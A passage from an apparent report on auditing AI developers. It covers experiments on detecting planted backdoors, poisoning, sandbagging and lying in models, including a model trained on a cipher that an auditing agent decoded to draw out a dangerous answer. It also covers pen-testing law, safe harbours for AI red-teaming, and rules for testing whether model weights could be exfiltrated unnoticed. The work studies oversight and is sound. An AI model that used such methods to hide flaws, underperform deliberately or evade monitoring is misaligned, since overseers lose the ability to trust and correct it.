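| What the agent could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Queries and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Queries, data and a standard safety test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Queries, data and a safety test the agent could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% |
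| All of these with the adaptable test, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data helped because the agent could learn from it what to ask. Several of the harmful models behaved well unless a question came in a certain form. In one case, which ordinary questions would have missed, the training data taught the model a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few examples, used it to ask a dangerous question, and got a dangerous answer.

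The figures in the 1% column are imprecise because each set-up had only 100 audits of benign models. A rate of 1% therefore means a single false alarm, and one unusually high score can move the threshold a long way. This probably explains much of the increase from 4.2% to 56.2% in the last two rows, since the same set-ups are almost equal at 5%. The advantage of training data over queries is large in both columns.

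Egler and colleagues studied a company checking its customers' work, and the agent could compare each model with the original. An outside auditor of Dunmore would face a much larger dataset and might have no clean version to compare against. Still, the experiment supports the case for outside-the-box access more directly than the games do, because it tests the effect of access to the data on its own.

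### When seeing the weights adds nothing

In some experiments, auditors did equally well without seeing inside the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a bias in one network by under-recording deaths among women farmers over 65. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for the bias with a tool for running calculations. It succeeded in all three attempts when the tool contained the weights, and in all three when the tool returned only predictions. It succeeded in two of three when it had no tool but was given the weights in its prompt and told to give a best estimate.

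The same pair then used real patient data in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026). They planted a flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with eight clean ones. Using queries alone, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also listed many other problems, which a client would have to pay someone to sort through. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures described real but minor features of the models, but 15% of the checkable reports had no basis that the researchers could find. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models.

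The researchers wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds to look for. They also gave Astra the weights of two networks, which barely improved its descriptions of them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this did not test whether weights help an auditor find one.

These models took between 11 and 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so an auditor can explore them thoroughly by calculation. A language model accepts far too many prompts for that. Liu and Yang mention a similar study in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one reading the weights. They conclude that the budget for queries and computation mattered more than seeing the weights, which is a reasonable conclusion for models of this size.

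Reading the weights alone can also be enough to identify a poisoned model. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which Astra got the weights of two small language models as text and could not run any code. In all ten attempts, it picked out the one that the researchers had poisoned during training. Few real auditors, however, will have a second model to compare with the suspect one.

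Goyal and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks, varying together the depth of access, the number of queries, and the size of the network that the auditor trained as a detector.

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger detector helped more than deeper access. The researchers used 1,650 small models for this.
- To discover whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input, access was decisive. The layers nearest the input helped most, probably because they retain the clearest trace of what the model actually received. This task used 1,500 small models.
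- To detect lies by four large language models, the auditor gained a good deal from the first hidden layer it could see and little from the rest. With kinds of lie that the detector had not met in training, more access did not always help, but a larger detector did.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could sometimes exchange one kind of access for another. If Dunmore refuses to reveal its model's internals, an auditor checking for discrimination might accept a higher query limit instead. An auditor who suspects Dunmore of tampering with the answers should not accept that deal. The exchange rates come from controlled conditions in which the researchers could train their detectors on many examples with known answers, but a real auditor may have no such examples.

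### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A planted flaw can be unrealistically easy to find. Training a model on a narrow set of examples may leave obvious traces in its activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in ordinary conversations, and the white-box tools worked unrealistically well. They added ten times as many unrelated examples to correct this. Auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find, and Liu and Yang named the three kinds of problem in their prompt.

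An auditing game can also be unrealistically hard. In the UK game, a team of experts trained the models specifically to fool the auditors. That is a fair test of an audit meant to catch a dishonest developer, but if a model learned to sandbag by accident, the sandbagging might be visible in its chain of thought.

An auditor can fail on a benchmark because the model hardly shows the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 AuditBench models derived from the smaller Qwen3-14B, only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the base model did. A detection method that relies on fine-tuning then worked on all seven. *AuditBench*'s main results, however, come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more than the original model did.

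The method used to plant a flaw in a test model can also favour one kind of access. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a test model stated its planted bias and how often black-box audits uncovered it. A benchmark full of models that readily state their biases will therefore make black-box access look better than it is. Nobody knows which training method best imitates the flaws of a future commercial model, so a result that holds across several methods deserves more weight than a high score on one.

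The games with human auditors are too few to give reliable rates. Experiments with AI auditors are easier to repeat, but the auditor in *AuditBench* was a small model, well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger model might use white-box tools better. None of these experiments varied an auditor's access to a developer's staff, network or premises.

### Scanning with and without a login

For networks, the nearest comparison is between credentialed and uncredentialed scans. The evidence comes from ordinary computer networks, not from AI developers.

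According to SecurityWeek, a credentialed scan reads a machine's software and settings directly, whereas a scanner without a login has to deduce and guess them. Suppose the supplier of the web server on one of Dunmore's staging machines has fixed a flaw without changing the version number. A scan from outside may raise a false alarm based on the old number, while a credentialed scan can detect the patch. A scan from outside can also miss an out-of-date program that never answers network requests. This error is more dangerous, because an intruder who got onto the machine by another route might use that program to gain administrator rights.

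In *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested how accurately seven of the most popular scanners identified flaws in a network. They concluded that a scanner is usable if it has credentials for the machines, but that satisfactory accuracy also takes manual work. Scanners have changed a good deal since 2011, but a login probably still helps, because its advantage follows from how scanning works. Since manual work is also needed, even a credentialed scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that Dunmore's staging servers are secure.

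Many organisations nevertheless scan without logging in, according to Tenable's *Maximize Your Vulnerability Scan Value with Authenticated Scanning*, which is based on the settings the company sees its own customers use. If Dunmore tells an auditor that its last scan was clean, the auditor should ask whether the scanner had a login, and for which machines. To reduce the risk of holding credentials for a new scan, the auditor can ask for a dedicated account with only the privileges the scan needs and make sure the scanner doesn't send the password unencrypted, as *Better Internal Vulnerability Scanning With Authentication* recommends.

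## Why a tester needs legal permission

An auditor using a login that Dunmore supplied and a thief using a stolen password can run the same scan on the same staging server, and the traffic may look identical. The auditor's scan is lawful because someone with the authority to permit it has done so. Trespass and burglary laws treat physical entry in much the same way. Good intentions give less legal protection than a newcomer might expect, and how much they give depends on the country.

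The cases below involve a police database, a charity's website and a county courthouse, not AI developers, but the same kinds of law would apply to a test of Dunmore's servers or office.

### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking, and it covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Under the Act, someone who gets into a computer with no permission acts "without authorization". Someone who has permission to use part of a computer, and uses that access to reach information the permission doesn't cover, "exceeds authorized access". Intentional damage without authorization is a separate offence, so a tester who has permission to scan a server may still break the law by deliberately crashing it.

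For years, US courts disagreed about whether people exceeded their authorised access by breaking a rule about how to use it. The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three in his favour. It held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not when they have a bad reason for looking at something they are allowed to see.

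Suppose Dunmore gives an auditor an account that can read the logs on a staging server, and the contract says the account is only for checking software updates. If the auditor reads the logs out of curiosity about Dunmore's customers, they break the contract but, after *Van Buren*, probably do not commit this federal crime. They may well commit it if they exploit a flaw to open another company's storage on the same machine. The ruling offers little protection to a tester who had no permission to use the computer at all. The Court also left open whether a contract alone, with no password or other technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

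The US Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual that covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, told prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring "exceeds authorized access" cases unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas. It made a narrow exception for agreements that forbid someone to open particular files or accounts under any circumstances. Prosecutors were not to treat breaking a public website's terms of service as a crime.

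The same policy told prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, the work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to make the kind of device or service being tested safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the policy put a longstanding informal position in writing.

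Another part of the policy may help an auditor with a contract more. Under it, prosecutors should not charge someone with access "without authorization" unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If Dunmore mistakenly lists another company's address and the auditor scans it in good faith, this rule should protect the auditor from a federal charge. The protection weakens if the other company objects, because the Department treats any further access as unauthorised once a tester has received and understood a clear written demand to stop.

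These are instructions to federal prosecutors, and the policy states that nobody can rely on them in court as a legal right. The Department can change them without asking Congress, and they do not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. The definition of research also may not cover some AI audits. An auditor who tries to steal weights from a test server is looking for a security flaw, but one who tests whether a model discriminates against women may not be.

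The policy has no effect on private lawsuits. The CFAA lets a person or company sue over a violation, usually if it caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal court in Georgia rejected a claim over an uninvited port scan, which checks which services a machine offers, because the scan had not impaired the machine and the cost of investigating it did not count. Congress broadened the law the following year to include the cost of responding to an offence, so the case now gives testers less protection.

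### Britain's ban and its unfinished reform

Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A person can commit this offence even if they steal and break nothing and fail to get access. Access is authorised if the person is entitled to control it or has the consent of someone who is. More serious offences cover acts that impair a computer, whether intentionally or recklessly.

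The Act has no defence for well-meaning testers. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated through a charity website after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, then worried that the site was fake. He altered the web address to see whether he could reach directories that should have been closed. The site was genuine, and his test set off an alarm. In 2005 a London court convicted him of unauthorised access and fined him £400, although the judge accepted that he had not meant to do damage. Under the American policy of 2022, a federal prosecutor would probably have declined a case like his.

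NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform, objects in *Now is the time to CyberUp* that the Act's blanket ban does not distinguish attackers from professionals acting in the public interest. British prosecutors can drop a case that is not in the public interest, and a senior police officer told one worried researcher to rely on this. Researchers replied in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026) that nobody can build a business or get professional insurance on that kind of assurance.

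Reform of the Computer Misuse Act has been slow. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* records that members of Parliament withdrew amendments on the subject to three bills between January 2025 and February 2026. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence that defendants could raise in court. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported that the government then included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, which the King announced in May 2026.

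People briefed on the plans told The Record in May that the defence would be very narrow, covering only scans of systems that face the internet. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would have to run the tests themselves instead of directing others, and be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held, or 0.4% of the workforce. The plans did not address tests by AI agents. The sources were unnamed and were describing a draft, so the final text may be quite different.

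Martin (2026) reported in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the bill was still "forthcoming" on 3 December 2026. Six days later, in *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a legal defence "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". Martin noted in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the accompanying plan did not specify who would qualify or under what conditions. For now, an auditor in Britain still needs consent. Testing an organisation with proper consent is already lawful, so the wording of the promise gives little indication of what would change.

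### Portugal's exemption for good-faith testing

In Portugal, any unauthorised access could previously be a crime in principle, according to the law firm ECIJA's commentary *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime*. According to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*, a decree that took effect on 3 April 2026 now exempts some good-faith testing from punishment, even if the system's owner never agreed to it.

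Portugal's decree sets strict conditions. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* explains that testers may look only for flaws that already exist and must use proportionate methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* says they must not violate protected personal data or act for economic gain, although the decree allows ordinary professional pay. They must report their findings immediately to the national cybersecurity centre, as Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* highlights. The decree also prohibits techniques such as phishing, stealing passwords and overwhelming a server with traffic.

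A real attacker would try several of those techniques, so a full penetration test could not rely on the exemption and would need the owner's consent. The exemption also protects testers only from punishment, so an owner whose service failed during an uninvited test could presumably still sue for the loss.

If Dunmore had staging servers in all three countries, the rules would roughly produce these results.

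| Test of a staging server | US federal prosecution, under the 2022 policy | UK | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone entitled to permit the test has consented | Lawful within the permission | Lawful within the permission | Lawful within the permission |
| A stranger finds a flaw without asking, does no harm and reports it | Prosecutors should decline the case | Possible offence, with no good-faith defence | Exempt if the stranger meets every condition |
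| The stranger also copies customers' personal data to prove the point | Harder to present as good faith | Possible offence, with no good-faith defence | Probably outside the exemption |

Consent is the safest option in every column, but it does not prevent all lawsuits. If an authorised test exposed customer records, Dunmore's customers could sue under privacy or contract law, because Dunmore could not waive their rights.

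### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

In 2019, an ordinary security test of Iowa's courts led to a case that shows what can happen when testers have their client's permission but someone else controls the building.

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs those courts, hired Coalfire Labs, a Colorado security company, which sent two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. They had written authorisation from the Judicial Branch, according to Goodin (2026) in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*. The rules of engagement, the written terms of the test, expressly allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, as long as the testers did no significant damage, according to Briefly's piece with the same title. The Judicial Branch had authorised physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement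 with Dallas County* (2026).

On 11 September 2019, the two men entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel and set off an alarm. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the men showed them their papers. Six law enforcement officials told the men they were free to go, according to Diaz's (2026) statement on the testers' behalf, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such work. The men went to jail on felony charges of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, and were released on $100,000 bail after about 20 hours.

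The papers were good evidence that the client, the court administration, wanted its buildings tested. But in September 2019 it said that it had not intended or expected the testers to force their way into a building. In a later joint statement with Coalfire, it acknowledged that the two organisations had interpreted the scope of the agreement (the systems, places, methods and times it covered) differently. Despite an explicit line about lockpicking, the two sides had different ideas of what would happen at night.

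The second problem was whose permission counted. The state courts used the building, but the county owned it and the county sheriff was responsible for guarding it. Even a clear document from the Judicial Branch would not have answered the sheriff's objection.

The two men were first charged with burglary, which in Iowa requires an intention to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside the building. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove this against men with written instructions to test the building's security. They reduced the charges to trespass, a misdemeanour that depends more directly on whether the men were allowed to be there, and dropped those charges early in 2020. KHAK's *Charges Dropped in Iowa Courthouse Break-ins*, which blamed a "simple miscommunication", reported that the men still felt their reputations had suffered. The men also faced similar accusations in neighbouring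 Polk County.

DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, they reached a settlement with Dallas County and Leonard. According to Diaz, the defendants would pay $600,000, and the testers would release their claims and have the case dismissed. The terms were not confidential.

No court decided whether the Judicial Branch could permit entry to a county building. The two testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it is weaker evidence than that, because both sides may have settled to avoid a trial. The size of the payment suggests that the county saw a serious risk of losing. It also suggests that testers who sincerely rely on signed papers may eventually win, though these two were jailed first.

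A client can permit testing only of what it controls, so Dunmore's consent does not cover the landlord's lobby, the data centre's doors or the cloud provider's equipment. The usual remedy is to have everyone who controls part of the target sign the authorisation, and to notify anyone who might respond to an alarm.

### Testing an AI product without a contract

Many people who test AI systems have no client. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave. Their only agreement is the terms of service they accepted when they signed up, which usually forbid this kind of use.

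In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), 23 researchers reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited many techniques that safety researchers use, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The companies could close an account without giving a reason, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven. They also knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research.

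In the clearest example, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the account of an artist investigating whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. It gave no warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, the company warned that if users infringed copyright and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

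An account ban can matter more to a researcher than a lawsuit that is never filed, because the researcher may need the same account for years of other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder tests or share their findings only with friends. Researchers also favour models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, because they can run these on their own machines without risking an account suspension for a forbidden prompt. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 researchers and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who gave up before starting, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

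Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, breaking a public service's terms is not a federal hacking crime, but the company can still sue the tester for breach of contract or try a civil claim under the CFAA. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI made a related argument in court, alleging that the newspaper had in effect hacked its product to produce the evidence.

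Another legal risk comes from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Copyright also protects software, so researchers feared that getting around an AI system's login limits or safety filters might violate the law too. The copyright owner can sue, and a wilful violation for commercial gain can be a crime. It is far from clear that a cleverly worded prompt counts as circumvention, but researchers without a legal department may not want to be the first to test the question in court.

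Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions to section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. By 2023, one exemption already covered good-faith security research. That year, a petitioner asked for another to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI, and supporters later argued that it should also cover other harmful outputs.

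The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights had accepted that the research was important, but she found that the problems researchers described came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, including account bans and terms of service, rather than from section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not have removed those obstacles. The refusal did not make the research illegal, but it left researchers with the existing security exemption and the same uncertainty about testing for bias and other harms that are not security flaws.

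### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from penalties if they meet certain conditions. Several AI companies had one in early 2024, but it usually covered only testing for traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two broader commitments.

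In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for testing and reporting. It agrees to treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, to bring no claim under the DMCA, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the test. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the work was done in good faith. Researchers must stay within the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for about 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

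The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company can provide it by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's own API key, so that the institution answers for any misuse. But companies might choose only friendly institutions. The alternative is an independent appeals process that restores wrongly suspended accounts.

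OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's limits unclear. HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, offered a standard safe harbour in 2026. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes the company's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor as a framework that customers can adopt alongside an earlier one for ordinary software. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, told the site that AI needed its own framework because a flaw might be an unintended bias, a privacy leak or a way around a safety feature rather than a conventional bug.

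Enderle also expected the framework to shield security companies from much of their liability if something went wrong. That seems too optimistic, because a company can waive only its own claims. If Dunmore adopts the framework, a researcher who breaks its filters need not fear a lawsuit from Dunmore, but the cloud provider and Dunmore's customers have made no such promise. A private company also cannot grant immunity from criminal law, although its consent may mean that access to its own machines was never unauthorised. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal covers only civil liability, and that governments would have to protect researchers from prosecution, for instance when a test makes a model generate illegal images.

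Legislators could go further and make good-faith testers immune from everyone's claims, but then the victims of a bad test might receive nothing. Suppose a researcher tricks Dunmore's assistant into revealing the records of a hospital that uses it. The hospital has to notify its patients, hire investigators and perhaps pay compensation. This immunity would prevent it from recovering these costs from the researcher, even if the researcher had been careless. Dunmore might also refuse to pay, on the ground that it did not cause the leak, which would leave the hospital bearing the cost of research that benefits the public.

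One answer is to protect testers only if they stay within published rules, use no more force than they need and stop when they reach personal data. They would then be safe from prosecution and from claims by the company they tested. Outsiders who suffered actual harm could still claim compensation, perhaps from insurance. Portugal's exemption and the proposal from Longpre and colleagues both have similar conditions, but neither sets up a way to pay victims.

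Attaching conditions to a safe harbour brings back some of the uncertainty it is supposed to remove, since somebody has to decide afterwards whether the researcher met them. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important point is that the company should not decide this alone, and they expect researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court if necessary. A graduate student with one account probably cannot afford a court case, though a large auditing firm can.

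## How permission for network scanning and physical tests is written

Suppose Dunmore hires an auditor to test whether a team with an ordinary employee's login could move a file the size of its model weights out of the cluster within two weeks without setting off an alarm. The auditor also wants to scan the staging servers and try to get into the office and the data centre. Consent makes these tests lawful only for the targets and methods it covers, so the two sides have many details to settle before testing starts.

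Network scans and physical tests usually need three documents. A contract covers price, confidentiality and liability. The rules of engagement set out how the testers will run, limit and stop the test. The testers can show the written authorisation, often only a page or two, to anyone who challenges them.

### Published models

The best public models for these documents come from government and banking. Scarfone and colleagues include a template for rules of engagement in their NIST guide, with headings for risks, people, schedule, equipment, communication, targets, methods, data and reporting. The parties decide what goes under each heading. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the client sign at the end. The signed document also authorises acts that company policy normally forbids, such as attacking a server.

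FedRAMP (2022), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, told testers to follow the NIST template and added minimum terms of its own. It has since started to replace that process, and FedRAMP (2026) keeps the old assessment templates online "for reference only". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) gives the effective date of the new rules as 4 July 2026 for one type of new certification and 1 January 2027 for existing ones, with some exceptions. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lists penetration testing as one of several ways for a provider to find flaws. The 2022 terms are therefore better evidence of what a demanding customer has asked for than of what a provider must accept today.

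Some large financial firms in the European Union must undergo threat-led penetration tests under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Testers imitate the criminals or states most likely to attack each firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which follows an older European framework called TIBER-EU. A financial regulator takes part in every phase and approves the scope, the testers and the plan of attack.

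A bank has three months from the regulator's notice to submit an outline plan, and six months to submit a scope document that its management body has approved. Research into likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, and the attack then lasts at least 12 weeks. A bank can therefore spend longer agreeing on the test than the testers spend attacking, even with fixed rules.

These documents show how other organisations have settled the points on which Dunmore and its auditor are likely to disagree, though none was written for AI developers and the banking rules don't bind Dunmore.

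### Targets, exclusions and other owners

The client and testers first negotiate a list of what the testers may access: internet address ranges, named machines, applications, and the floors and rooms of a building. Scarfone and colleagues consider it crucial to also list the systems that are off limits, by address and preferably by name. Their example is a payroll database that the client cannot risk losing.

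Dunmore will want a long list of exclusions because it fears an outage, but the auditor will want a short one because attackers ignore such lists and an excluded machine may be the weakest. Under the EU rules, a bank must list all its critical functions and explain why it has left any out of the test. For each function it includes, it must also identify the supporting systems and name any outside supplier that runs them. FedRAMP warned cloud providers that the tester might record their refusal of a required type of attack as a high-risk finding.

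An auditor could adapt both ideas by publishing Dunmore's exclusions, and the reasons for them, alongside the results. Dunmore could still exclude a fragile machine to protect it, but could not imply that the machine had passed.

A list of addresses can also go out of date. If Dunmore deletes a cloud server after the parties sign, the provider may give its public address to another customer within a week. The testers should check the list again just before they start.

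When part of the target sits on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too, according to Scarfone and colleagues. FedRAMP made the cloud provider responsible for getting these approvals before the test, including from internet companies, hosting services and the leaseholders of buildings. This makes sense because Dunmore, unlike the auditor, has contracts with its suppliers. The auditor should still ask to see the approvals.

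The largest cloud companies publish standing rules for testing so that they don't have to negotiate with every customer. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have for years let customers test their own resources without asking first. Amazon limits this permission to listed services and forbids flooding attacks. Microsoft forbids denial-of-service tests and attempts to reach other customers' data. Google expects customers to confine tests to their own projects and obey its acceptable-use policy. These rules let Dunmore's auditor attack the software on a staging server, but not the provider's infrastructure that the server runs on.

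The companies can change these rules at any time, so the auditor should reread them before the test and keep a dated copy. A smaller company that rents out AI chips may have no such policy, in which case Dunmore needs a signed letter from it.

### Methods, and whether to test the live system

Permission for a "penetration test" is too vague on its own. If the testers will crack passwords, for example, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to specify how they will obtain them, such as by capturing network traffic or copying a file from a server. They also want it to list prohibited acts, such as creating or changing files, clearly enough that everyone interprets them the same way. The Iowa courthouse case shows how much trouble can follow when the client and tester interpret the same permission differently.

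The parties often disagree about whether to test the live system or a copy. Crashing a copy does not affect customers, and the client can fill the copy with invented personal data. Scarfone and colleagues suggest using a copy for techniques likely to stop a service, but warn that copies usually differ from the original in ways that hide flaws. FedRAMP did not accept development or test environments as substitutes because they are "rarely identical" to the live service, which it expected to be robust enough to survive the test. The EU rules also require tests on live systems, with risk assessments and supervision.

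According to Dunmore, the choice between a copy and the live system depends on what the auditor wants to find out. A copy of a staging server is good enough to test whether an exploit works, but it is a poor way to test whether the alarm goes off when someone moves a huge file, because the alarm and the people who respond to it are part of the live system.

There is a similar disagreement over whether Dunmore's defences should stay on during a test. FedRAMP told providers to let testers' traffic through firewalls and their fake emails through spam filters. This reveals flaws that the filters would otherwise hide, and shows how staff respond to a convincing email. But it shows little about whether an attacker would have got through the filters, and an auditor testing Dunmore's alarms has to leave them on.

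The European Commission allows testers who get stuck to receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next stage. The control team, a small group of the bank's own staff, can provide it. The plan describes possible leg-ups in advance, and the final report records those the testers received. Without that record, a reader might think that the testers had broken in without help.

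### What a rate limit costs

A client worried about overloading its network will ask for a slow scan. The cost of this is easy to calculate. Services listen on numbered ports, and under TCP, the protocol most of them use, a machine has 65,535 usable ports. If the auditor sends one probe to each port on 500 machines, that makes:

65,535 × 500 = 32,767,500 probes

The scan takes 9.1 hours at 1,000 probes a second and 91 hours at 100. If Dunmore permits scanning only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the faster scan needs two nights and the slower one twelve. The slower scan would use up most of a two-week test before the testers had attacked anything.

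These are minimum times because they exclude repeated probes and the work of identifying the software behind an open port. A vulnerability scan also generates much more traffic than a port scan.

A rate of 1,000 probes a second is a fairly light load. If the scanner spreads them evenly, each machine receives two a second, and the total traffic is about half a megabit a second, less than an ordinary video call. Problems are more likely at a firewall that has to track every attempted connection, or at an old device that handles unexpected traffic badly. The parties might therefore start at 100 a second, watch the firewall, and raise the rate if nothing goes wrong.

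They could also scan fewer ports or fewer machines. Checking only the 1,000 most commonly used ports on each machine takes 500,000 probes, or about 83 minutes at the slow rate, but it will miss a forgotten service on an unusual port. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that when machines have similar settings, scanning a small sample can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands. The auditor should choose the sample, since Dunmore could otherwise offer its best-maintained machines.

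Password guessing needs its own limit because many systems lock an account after a few wrong attempts. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, a security company's standard terms, allows at most one attempt per account per hour when testers try common passwords across many accounts. At that rate, trying 100 passwords on every account takes just over four days.

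Testing at night disturbs fewer people, but there may be nobody around to restart a failed server. It shows how the night shift responds to an attack, which may differ from how the day shift would. If Dunmore has customers around the world, it may not have a quiet period.

### Logins and who knows about the test

Dunmore may hesitate to give an outsider an administrator's login. Scarfone and colleagues recommend creating a new account for each tester who needs one, never sharing it, and disabling or deleting it after the test. Dunmore can then see what each tester did. The auditor could use an administrator account for the credentialed scan and an account with an ordinary employee's permissions for the attempt to remove the file. Using the administrator account for both would test whether an administrator, rather than an ordinary employee, could remove the file.

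FedRAMP required cloud providers to give testers two complete customer accounts on the live service. The testers could then check whether one customer could reach another's data by attacking one account from the other, without involving a real customer.

Deciding whom to tell about the test is harder. Dunmore's security manager will want to warn the engineers on duty, who might otherwise spend a night responding to a simulated break-in as if it were real. The auditor will want to keep the test secret, because staff who know about it pay closer attention. Scarfone and colleagues add that administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an announced test and loosen them afterwards.

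Under the EU rules, only the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence researchers and the regulator may know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name where possible. The staff who defend the network, known as the blue team, find out when it is over. If they notice the attack earlier, the control team must keep their response from escalating too far.

Defenders can also cause damage during a test. The European Commission requires the bank to assess the risk that the blue team's response will interrupt a critical service or corrupt data. At Dunmore, an engineer who believed someone was stealing the weights might reasonably disconnect the whole cluster. At least one person who knows about the test must therefore be able to reach that engineer quickly, at any hour.

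In an open test, the auditor can give the defenders the addresses the testers will work from, so that the defenders can tell the test from a real attack. Some clients then set their monitoring to ignore those addresses, which would make a test of Dunmore's alarm worthless.

### Stop conditions and emergency contacts

Each side needs to name a contact who can be reached by phone throughout the test, and a substitute. FedRAMP asked for a technical contact and a backup for each subsystem or application that the test might include. The rules of engagement should give these people authority to stop the test themselves, because a manager may not be reachable at night.

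The parties also have to define what counts as an incident. Scarfone and colleagues recommend stopping work on affected systems if the testers cause a failure or find signs of a real intruder. If there is a real intruder, continued testing could destroy evidence or confuse the people responding to the break-in. The rules should also say who can let the testers resume.

Dunmore will want the right to stop the test at any time and for any reason. The auditor may fear that Dunmore will stop it just as the testers get close to something embarrassing. Under the EU rules, the head of the control team may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data, equipment or critical services at risk, but an AI audit usually has no regulator to judge whether circumstances are exceptional. A workable compromise is to let Dunmore stop the test immediately and let the auditor publish when Dunmore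 stopped it and what reason Dunmore gave.

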